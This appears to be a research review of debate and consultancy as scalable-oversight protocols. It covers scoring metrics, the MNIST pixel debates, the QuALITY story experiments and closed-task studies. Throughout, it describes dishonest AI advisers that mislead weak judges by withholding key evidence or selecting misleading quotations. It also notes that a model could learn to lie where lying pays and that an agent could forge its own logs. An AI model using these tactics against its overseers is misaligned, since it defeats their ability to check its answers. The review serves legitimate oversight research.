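Direct answering without the source sets a low baseline when there is a hidden text. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge answering this way has less information than the judge of a debate, so a win for debate may only show that quotations help. Direct answering with the source lets us compare the gain from debate with the gain from reading the text. If the judge scores 55 per cent without the text, 85 per cent with it and 76 per cent after a debate, the debate has achieved 21 of the 30 points gained by reading the text.

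Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over direct answering without the article, ideally with a score near that of a judge who has it. On closed tasks there is no text to restore, and direct answering becomes harder to beat.

Direct answering is a poor baseline when the judge's job is to mark a proposed solution, because solving a problem and checking a solution are different tasks. A closer baseline, which Elasky and colleagues call opening-only consultancy, shows the judge the solution with no arguments for or against it. With OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate scored a macro-F1 of 0.746 and full consultancy scored 0.682, but the judge that saw only the solution scored 0.750. Without that baseline, an experimenter would have reported a gain from debate, when in fact the consultant's speeches had made the judge worse.

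### Counting the verdicts

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. When the judge accepts or rejects an answer, there are four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, FN the right answers rejected, FP the wrong answers accepted and TN the wrong answers rejected. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

Accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 60 per cent of wrong ones. With an adviser who is right half the time, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 per cent. With an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 85 per cent. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, and in the second the judge would have scored 90 per cent by always agreeing. If an experimenter reports the two error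 rates separately, readers can estimate accuracy for their own adviser, but only roughly, because the error rates can also change with the adviser. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had chosen than against wrong answers it had been assigned at random, probably because a consultant chooses wrongly on the harder questions.

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones:

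macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)].

Each fraction is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The second fraction is the same score computed for wrong answers.

Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, adds the two recalls and subtracts one:

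J = TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) − 1.

This is the same J used earlier to measure how much of a training reward remains after a judge's random errors. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for any judge who guesses, no matter how often they guess "accept". Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, which rescales J so that guessing scores 50 per cent.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

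MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It also gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. Unlike J, it changes with the share of correct answers. If a judge never rejects anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the usual convention is to report 0.

Judges can rank differently on these scores even when the scores are calculated from the same verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges who look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other responses. Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A has a higher Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49). Their Matthews coefficients, calculated from the same counts, are almost equal, at 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B.

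Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare AI models. If one model breaks a rule ten percentage points more often than another, the difference measured with a judge whose J is 0.6 will average six points, so a higher J keeps more of the real difference. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2 per cent of the time, against 70.7 for macro-F1 and 67.5 for accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates evenly from the whole range, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the margins could differ among judges people would consider using.

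A high J does not make a judge right for every job. Someone who has to check each flag by hand may prefer judge B, who raises 116 flags, to judge A, who raises 196. J also gives the two error rates equal weight, although accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm in training than rejecting a right one.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because one-sided advocacy makes judges agree more often, which can raise their accuracy. In their example, a judge always agrees with a consultant who is right 60.8 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts all 608 right ones and all 392 wrong ones. Accuracy is 60.8 per cent and J is 0. The F1 score is 1,216 / 1,608, or 0.756, for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.378.

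They present this as what happened in consultancy with two Claude Opus models, but the results table in the same post gives that pairing a macro-F1 of 0.615, so the judge cannot have agreed with the consultant every time in the runs behind the table. The arithmetic still explains why they distrusted accuracy.

Michael objected that macro-F1 is also biased, towards judges who spread their verdicts evenly. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. The one who accepts half the answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one who accepts 90 per cent gets about 0.40. (Michael gave 0.18 for the second judge, which overstates the gap, but he was right about its direction.) If consultancy makes judges agreeable and debate only makes them less so, debate will score higher without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

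The researchers accepted the point and checked whether it explained their results. On programming problems with a pair of Qwen models, the judge accepted 79.0 per cent of solutions after a debate and 86.4 per cent after a consultancy. Random guessers with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the actual difference was about fourteen points. The researchers also recomputed the comparison using accuracy, balanced accuracy and Youden's J. Debate had a significant lead in five of the eight combinations of models and subject, and it kept that lead in all five under each of these scores.

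So debate led under either score in these experiments, but the choice of score greatly affected the size of its lead. For the same Qwen pair on programming, the lead was 7.6 percentage points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy. Rescoring also does not address Michael's other complaint, because we cannot learn from an honest adviser's transcripts how the judge would fare against a dishonest one, however we score them.

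### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring protocols by the judge's accuracy. They describe a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always accepts that answer. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. With a weak judge, OpenTrust would therefore score higher than most protocols, although it provides no oversight. Assigning the adviser a side removes that problem but makes consultancy a weak baseline. If debate beats it, that shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. Either way, the accuracy of consultancy depends on an assumption about how often the adviser will lie.

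Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), asks how much more an adviser earns by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose the judge puts 0.8 on the answer an honest agent defends and 0.6 on the answer a liar defends. Then

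ASD = log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29.

A judge limited to yes-or-no verdicts would side with the adviser in both conversations, for an accuracy of 50 per cent under assigned roles. That accuracy doesn't reflect the slightly higher probability the judge gives to honesty, which is what matters if the probabilities serve as rewards. OpenTrust gives both agents a probability of 1, so its ASD is zero, even if today's models make it look accurate. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the same transcript is used to score both sides, and p⊥ = 1 − p⊤. If the judge in such a debate gives the truth a probability of 0.8, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39.

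The logarithm becomes infinite when a judge is completely certain, so in practice Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which is 0.4 in the example. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the average of p⊤ − p⊥ is Youden's J, and accuracy in an evenly split assigned consultancy is (J + 1) / 2, so accuracy and this version of ASD rank protocols in the same order. The case against accuracy is therefore strongest for open consultancy, and for judges whose probabilities contain information that their verdicts leave out.

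To demonstrate the benchmark, Sudhir and colleagues ran it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five versions of stronger agents, some with a calculator. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy did worse than both rewarding agents for agreeing with the judge's unaided opinion and showing the judge a single argument without letting it ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the questioning gave consultants more opportunity to manipulate the judge. The consultancy result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence about consultancy in general because the test used one small judge and one easy subject.

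ASD also has limits. The experimenter has to tell a model to lie and assume that it lies about as well as a system with a reason to lie. Even when the average is positive, lying may score higher than telling the truth on some questions, and a model that learns to recognise those questions will have an incentive to lie on them.

The choice of comparison therefore depends on what the experiment is for:

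| Question | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge resist an adviser who may be lying? | Assigned consultancy | Accuracy with an even split, or Youden's J |
| Does rebuttal add anything to hearing both sides? | Double consultancy, one consultant per answer | Accuracy |
| Would the protocol improve on today's model? | Open consultancy, and plain deference to the model | Accuracy at the model's actual error rate |
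| How much of a hidden text reaches the judge? | Direct answering without and with the source | Accuracy |
| Does criticism help the judge mark solutions? | The solution alone, without advocacy | Balanced accuracy, with both error rates |
| Would the judge's rewards favour honesty? | The judge's unaided probabilities | Agent score difference |

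## Tasks where the judge cannot see the source

Debate has its best results on tasks where the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. Researchers first tried it on such tasks in 2018, using pictures because language models could not yet hold a debate. They moved on to short stories in 2022.

### A picture seen through a few pixels

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate between agents more capable than the judge. They had no such agents, so they gave ordinary agents more information than the judge. As the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, using only a few pixels picked at random from the pen strokes. It got 59.4 per cent of the digits right from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

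In the debate, two agents see the whole image. One names the true digit and the other commits to a false one. They take turns revealing a pixel, and the judge picks the digit it finds more likely. Neither agent can lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose pixels that mislead. Both agents were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. Irving's group played the game against all nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the honest agent only if every lie failed. The honest agent won on 88.9 per cent of the images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

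Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest agent considerably. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. When the liar had to commit, most of its successful lies claimed that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving's group attributed this to the rule that agents could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the rule kept the honest agent from showing one. Documents raise the same difficulty, because a debater cannot prove that a passage is absent by quoting it.

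The same group also played an informal version with people, in which the debaters argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which she reveals. If Alice says that a spot is green and Bob does not use his pixel to prove her wrong, the judge can infer that she was probably right. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they published no figures.

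The digit experiment compared pixels picked by two opponents with pixels picked at random, so it could not show whether a single adviser would have done as well. In 2026 researchers re-examined the game and added a consultant, which names what the image shows and reveals the four squares, out of 36, that make the judge most confident in that answer. They used images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, and made a second version of each dataset without the simplest visual cues. They mainly measured how often the agent correctly named what the image showed.

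With a judge trained on random squares, much as in 2018, consultancy became less accurate the harder the consultant searched, because the search found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. The loss ranged from 3 to 23 percentage points across the six collections. Debate stayed about equally accurate however hard the agents searched, and at full strength it led consultancy by 5 to 23 points. The opponent stopped the first agent from fooling the judge but added little else, since debate was never as much as three points better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares, which requires no debaters.

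Debate's lead disappeared once the judge was trained on squares that the agents picked to persuade it. When the judge could also see the agent's claim, it reached 94.4 per cent on the digits in consultancy and at most 94.1 per cent in debate. On the altered clothing pictures, the best debate was ahead by less than a percentage point. These judges mostly believed the agent, but they marked down claims that the squares contradicted, which was enough to make honesty the agent's better strategy.

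The 2018 result is therefore weaker evidence for debate than it first seemed. This lesson may not carry over to text, because a few random lines of a book seldom answer a question about its plot, while a few random squares of a digit give a fair idea of the digit. Training the judge also required correct labels, which an overseer will not have for the questions that most need oversight.

### Stories the judge has not read

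Many of the text experiments use QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. Experimenters usually take the hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but unhurried readers got right. They keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helps the judge little because the stories are fiction. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

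The first attempts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three short extracts as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the whole story, so the text was not fully hidden. They answered some questions with only the story, some with the extracts as well, and some with the extracts and the arguments. They did worst with only the story and best with the story and extracts. The arguments brought no clear improvement, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

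Those writers had argued without seeing each other's work, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether rebuttal might help. It added a counter-argument to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the extracts and 72.2 per cent when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were fairly sure, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 per cent. Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect.

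In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Under the scoring rule, a judge who declares even odds and stops immediately scores −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24, so consultancy judges would on average have scored better by declaring even odds at the start. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months after the first debates. The difference remained just significant when they allowed for variation between judges.

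When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate showed no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one. An opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that a consultant is lying. The experiment included only 163 debates and consultancies in all, so it could also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

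In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried to make model debaters more persuasive. Their debaters were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude and Mixtral, all long since superseded. In the strongest setting, a debater drafted 16 versions of each argument and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions from these debates and consultancies. Model judges gave verdicts on the same questions and a larger set.

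The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the two studies that hid the whole story.

| Study | Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more (estimate) |
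| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

It is not clear why model debaters helped in 2024 and not in 2023. Selection among drafts cannot fully explain the difference, because debate already beat consultancy without it in an early pilot that Khan's group ran with human judges and the same long-context version of GPT-4 that Michael's group used. Prompts may explain some of the difference, since Michael's group acknowledged that they might not have tuned theirs enough. Michael's group may also have used questions that were harder for a model to argue, because they left out any that a sentence or two of the story would settle.

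### What an opponent brings out

Michael and colleagues published transcripts in which different judges were given the same question, some with an opposing debater and some without. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

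In the debate, the dishonest debater, who argued for the wrong answer, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and fits the wrong answer well. The opponent quoted the Cubans' complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them, and later the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice of theirs in a stolen car. The judge also asked the dishonest debater for a longer extract from the sale. It showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket, which supported the opponent's case. The judge's probability for the correct answer went from 50 per cent to 30, then 60, then 99. The judge's explanation of the verdict noted that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the opponent's evidence.

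The consultant who defended the wrong answer opened with the same remark about disturbances, along with Pashkov's orders and a file that listed the Cubans as arms buyers, but left out the invoice and the complaint about being framed. The judge had no reason to ask about either, stayed at 50 per cent, told the consultant to go on, and in the end did not reach the right answer.

The researchers picked this pair of transcripts to illustrate the contrast, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is. They also counted errors, and found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues, who read every transcript in which their human judges went wrong, put the rate of this failure at 74 per cent.

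In feedback sessions, Michael's judges learned to ask for specific lines around a quotation, request long extracts from the beginning and end of the story, or present the rival account to the consultant to see the response. The consultants learned to seem cooperative when the judge grew suspicious, and to say that the text held no evidence for the other answer. An honest consultant may say the same, and a judge who has not read the story cannot tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 per cent of the time.

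Quoting more of the source does not solve this problem. The human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together, and over a whole session they revealed 5.8 per cent of it, against 3.5 per cent in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. The opponent in a debate helped by choosing different passages. Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent also made unsupported claims more credible, because a judge could reason that the other debater would have attacked a false one.

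If this is how debate works, more persuasive experts should make consultancy worse and debate better, and Khan and colleagues found both effects. They rated 20 model debaters with Elo scores, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

With 16 drafts each, GPT-4 Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 Turbo −60, which implies that GPT-4 Turbo would win about 76 in 100 debates between them. Khan's group also rated each model separately on the two sides. Each model did better when defending the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for stronger debaters, so judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. With consultants, extra persuasiveness helped the wrong answer more, and judges became less accurate. Khan's group suspect that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so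 most of the room for improvement was in defending wrong ones.

This is encouraging for debate, because a developer can reward persuasiveness without knowing the right answer. But the stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and invented fewer. On QuALITY, persuasiveness seems to depend partly on citing the story well, which favours the side the story supports. The result may not hold where persuasion depends less on evidence. Choosing among 16 drafts also selects for persuasiveness less strongly than training does, and when Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters on QuALITY, the gain in accuracy was small.

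### How much of the gain is retrieval

Debaters might help a judge who has not read the story by finding the passages that matter, or by making arguments that help the judge reason about them. Khan and colleagues tried to separate these effects by running debate and consultancy with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. GPT-4 Turbo as judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an expert defending the wrong answer could more easily make things up. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest expert more than the honest one.

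Longer exchanges did not help the model judges either. Their accuracy in debates was highest after one or two rounds, before the debaters had much chance to answer each other. The results of Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, which leaves out rebuttal, suggest that rebuttal helps judges little. Human judges also seem to have relied mainly on the quotations, since 81 per cent of those surveyed in Khan's study said they mostly used them to decide.

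The 2022 results fit this picture better than they first appear to. Extracts for both answers helped in Parrish's experiments too, and adding arguments to those extracts brought no further improvement. Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate worked for them and not for Parrish's group. Their debates could run longer, and their judges could ask questions but could not look at the story. Asking questions is probably not the main reason, since Khan's human judges did just as well when they only read a finished transcript. Length is harder to rule out for human judges, because Khan's debates always ran for three rounds. The hidden story seems the most likely reason, because a judge who can skim the text for a minute or two depends less on what the debaters choose to show.

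Debate adds little when the judge can read the whole text. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly when it could read the story, and 76 per cent when it judged a debate without seeing the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that without an information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker model directly. So part of debate's lead on QuALITY, and perhaps most of it, comes from the debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, and the lead does not show that hearing a debate makes a judge reason better.

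The gain is still not trivial, because a supervisor who cannot read the source may benefit most from an opponent who looks for what a consultant would leave out.

### Documents and agent logs

In many real tasks, the judge cannot read the whole source. A lawyer may need to know whether any of several thousand contracts lets a supplier end the agreement early. A doctor may want to know whether a long medical record mentions a reaction to a drug. A supervisor may want to know whether an AI agent turned off a safety check, but be unable to read every entry in the log of commands it ran and files it changed. Two models with access to the whole log could each point the supervisor to the entries that support their answer.

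The experiments described so far tested none of these. They used small images and stories of about 5,000 words, and the tasks with hidden articles in Kenton and colleagues' nine-task study also involve reading comprehension. Khan's group and Michael's both say that much larger bodies of evidence remain an open question. Michael's group see some promise because their debates revealed so little of each story, so a judge might need to see only a small part of a much longer source.

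The judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether the honest debater can find the right passage. Even in Khan's debates about short stories, the honest side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67 per cent of human judges' wrong verdicts. Today's models should search a text better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but a log may be hundreds of times longer than a story, and the decisive entry may look harmless until the debater reads it alongside another from hours earlier.

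Some questions also have no decisive passage. Khan's group found that the correct answer was hard to show with quotations in about a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates. For example, a debater can show that an agent sent data outside the company by quoting the entry that records it, but no single entry can show that the agent never did. The judge then has to rely on the opposing debater's failure to find such an entry, which is good evidence only if that debater is thorough and has a reason to look.

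The judge must also be able to trust the source. The quotation tool works for a published story because nobody in the debate can change the text. If an agent writes its own log, a debater can accurately quote a false entry, and the tool will mark the quotation as genuine. The log would have to come from the operating system or another recorder that the agent cannot alter.

Finally, an information gap sometimes exists only because someone chose not to show the judge the source. A current model can read a 5,000-word story, but the experimenters hid it to create a gap. Where it is practical for the judge to read the contract or the log, a developer should try that first, since giving the judge the source beat debate by a wide margin with GPT-4 Turbo. Debate is more useful where the source is too long for the judge, or where the judge is a person with only an hour available.

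## Tasks where the judge sees everything but knows less

When the judge and the debaters can all see the same material, a debater can't help by revealing something the judge hasn't seen. A debate about a chemistry question or a logic puzzle can help only if the judge can follow an argument they would not have thought of. In a 2024 study of questions like these, debate gave judges little or no improvement over answering alone. In a 2026 study of similar questions, weak judges did better when the two strong models were free to change their answers than they did after a debate.

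### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the 2024 study at Google DeepMind. They tested six protocols on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with each of four language models serving as judge, which took about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, also filled the debater and consultant roles. These models are now far out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

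In three tasks, the judge could not see the article. The first used QuALITY, the story questions from the earlier experiments. The second used BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, graduate-level science questions, with an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the hidden article.

The five closed tasks were GPQA without the explanations, exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA). The two candidate answers were short programs in the mathematics task and chains of reasoning in the logic task, where one chain had been altered to be wrong. The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

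The six protocols were direct answering with the article, direct answering without it, and the assigned and open versions of consultancy and debate. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but assigned consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate's lead on the image task may be noise, because the paper reports it as significant in the main text but as an exception to the significant differences in an appendix.

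Debate's results against direct answering without the article were much less consistent:

| Judge | Article hidden | Closed tasks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

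All four judges did best of all when they could read the article themselves.

For closed tasks, the middle two rows matter most. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was as capable as the debaters. The other two judges showed a small gain or none, and one result at p = 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence of a gain.

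Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. They suspect that developers tune models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. This would give direct answering an advantage that some training in judging might remove. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it in this study.

### Objections the judge could not use

To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts from closed tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles. In eleven of these, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. Logic puzzles should suit debate well, because a judge can check their short steps one at a time. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so it apparently missed flaws that it could find as a debater.

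The other twelve transcripts came from TruthfulQA, where the errors had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question, and in another two the honest debater argued badly. One error came from the judge's own faulty logic, and one question depended on an outside fact the judge could not check.

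The researchers read only cases where the judge was wrong, so the transcripts don't show how often an objection prevented a mistake. In some of them, the judge was wrong despite a correct objection.

### When the strong model picks its own answer

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected slightly more of the right answers and many more of the wrong ones.

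Which protocol is more accurate overall then depends on how often the strong model is right. Let r be the share of questions it gets right, h the judge's accuracy on those questions, and c the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = rh + (1 − r)c.

Suppose the judge in consultancy accepts the model's answer 90 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so h = 0.90 and c = 0.10, while in debate h = 0.82 and c = 0.45. These figures are invented to fit the pattern that Kenton and colleagues found. The first three values of r below are the shares of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro actually got right on the hidden-article, closed and image tasks.

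| Strong model right | Always accept its answer | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88.0% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| 84% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 71% | 71.0% | 66.8% | 71.3% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 67.2% |

With these numbers, consultancy is more accurate than debate only when the model is right more than about 81 per cent of the time. The measured results were roughly similar. Open consultancy led overall on the hidden-article tasks. On the closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

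In the example, though, consultancy never beats accepting the model's answer. A judge who agrees equally often with right and wrong answers only adds noise to the answers of a model that is usually right. Debate beats acceptance when the model is right less than about 71 per cent of the time.

Debate looks better in this comparison if the verdicts are to serve as training rewards. Youden's J (h + c − 1) is 0.27 for debate in this example but 0 for consultancy, so consultancy's verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, even at r = 88 per cent, where consultancy is more accurate. At that r, 12 per cent of the answers that the judge accepts after a consultancy are wrong, the same share as before judging, compared with about 8 per cent after a debate. This is probably the study's best evidence for debate, because a developer who trains on a judge's approval most needs the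 judge to notice when the model is wrong.

### Better debaters helped less

On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. If that held in general, debate would improve by itself as models improved. Kenton and colleagues tested it with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without a choice among four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them, and calculated Elo scores from the results. (Their formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61 per cent of debates instead of 64.)

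Debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate on the hidden-article tasks, though by less than in Khan's study. On the closed tasks, the ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, particularly on closed tasks, but that advantage seemed to grow with the debater's rating only when the article was hidden. The researchers suggest that a judge who can see everything depends less on what the debaters say.

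However, the debaters in this test wrote only opening arguments, and on a closed task a stronger debater could help mainly by writing better rebuttals. The result gives reason to doubt that better debaters will automatically help on closed tasks, but they still might.

Other changes to the set-up made little difference. Accuracy did not change significantly when the exchange ran for one round instead of three, when the debaters wrote one draft instead of four, or when the judge saw six worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made it less accurate. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning in the transcript. Judges also tended to favour the answer in a particular position, more so in debate than under other protocols, but randomising the order of the answers kept this from distorting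 the averages.

### Letting the models settle it themselves

If a weak judge can't make use of a correct objection, perhaps the other strong model can. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* develops this idea from mediation, in which a third party helps two sides reach agreement and does not rule between them. The protocol has four steps:

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasoning in four or five steps. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
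2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every point on which they conflict. For each point, it states which side has the stronger argument or calls a tie.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns. The judge then reads their final positions and chooses an answer, and may overrule them even if they agree.

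The second step is meant to find the crux, the premise or inference that the disagreement depends on. In one test question, the models had to give the correct intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. In the debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds, and it kept returning to 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. The crux is whether that sum uses all four numbers. Under disagreement resolution, a model that detects the missing seven can change its answer. The judge got this question right under both protocols, but a weaker judge might have been swayed by GPT-4o's complaint that fractions were needlessly complicated.

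The researchers tested two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The questions came from GPQA; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. The researchers used only the 620 questions where exactly one model of a pair started with the right answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

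| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model of the pair, alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of question set, model pair and judge, and eight of those leads were statistically significant. The largest lead, 27.5 percentage points, came when Gemma 3 4B judged GPQA questions on which GLM and Kimi disagreed.

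The jump from 19.6 per cent overstates how much the protocols help, because the judge alone had to choose among all the options, whereas a judge who hears two models, one of which is right, could score 50 per cent by guessing. Debate did no better than guessing. Double consultancy beat debate with both pairs of models, and with GPT-4o and Claude it also beat disagreement resolution. A developer who always took the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6 per cent without any protocol.

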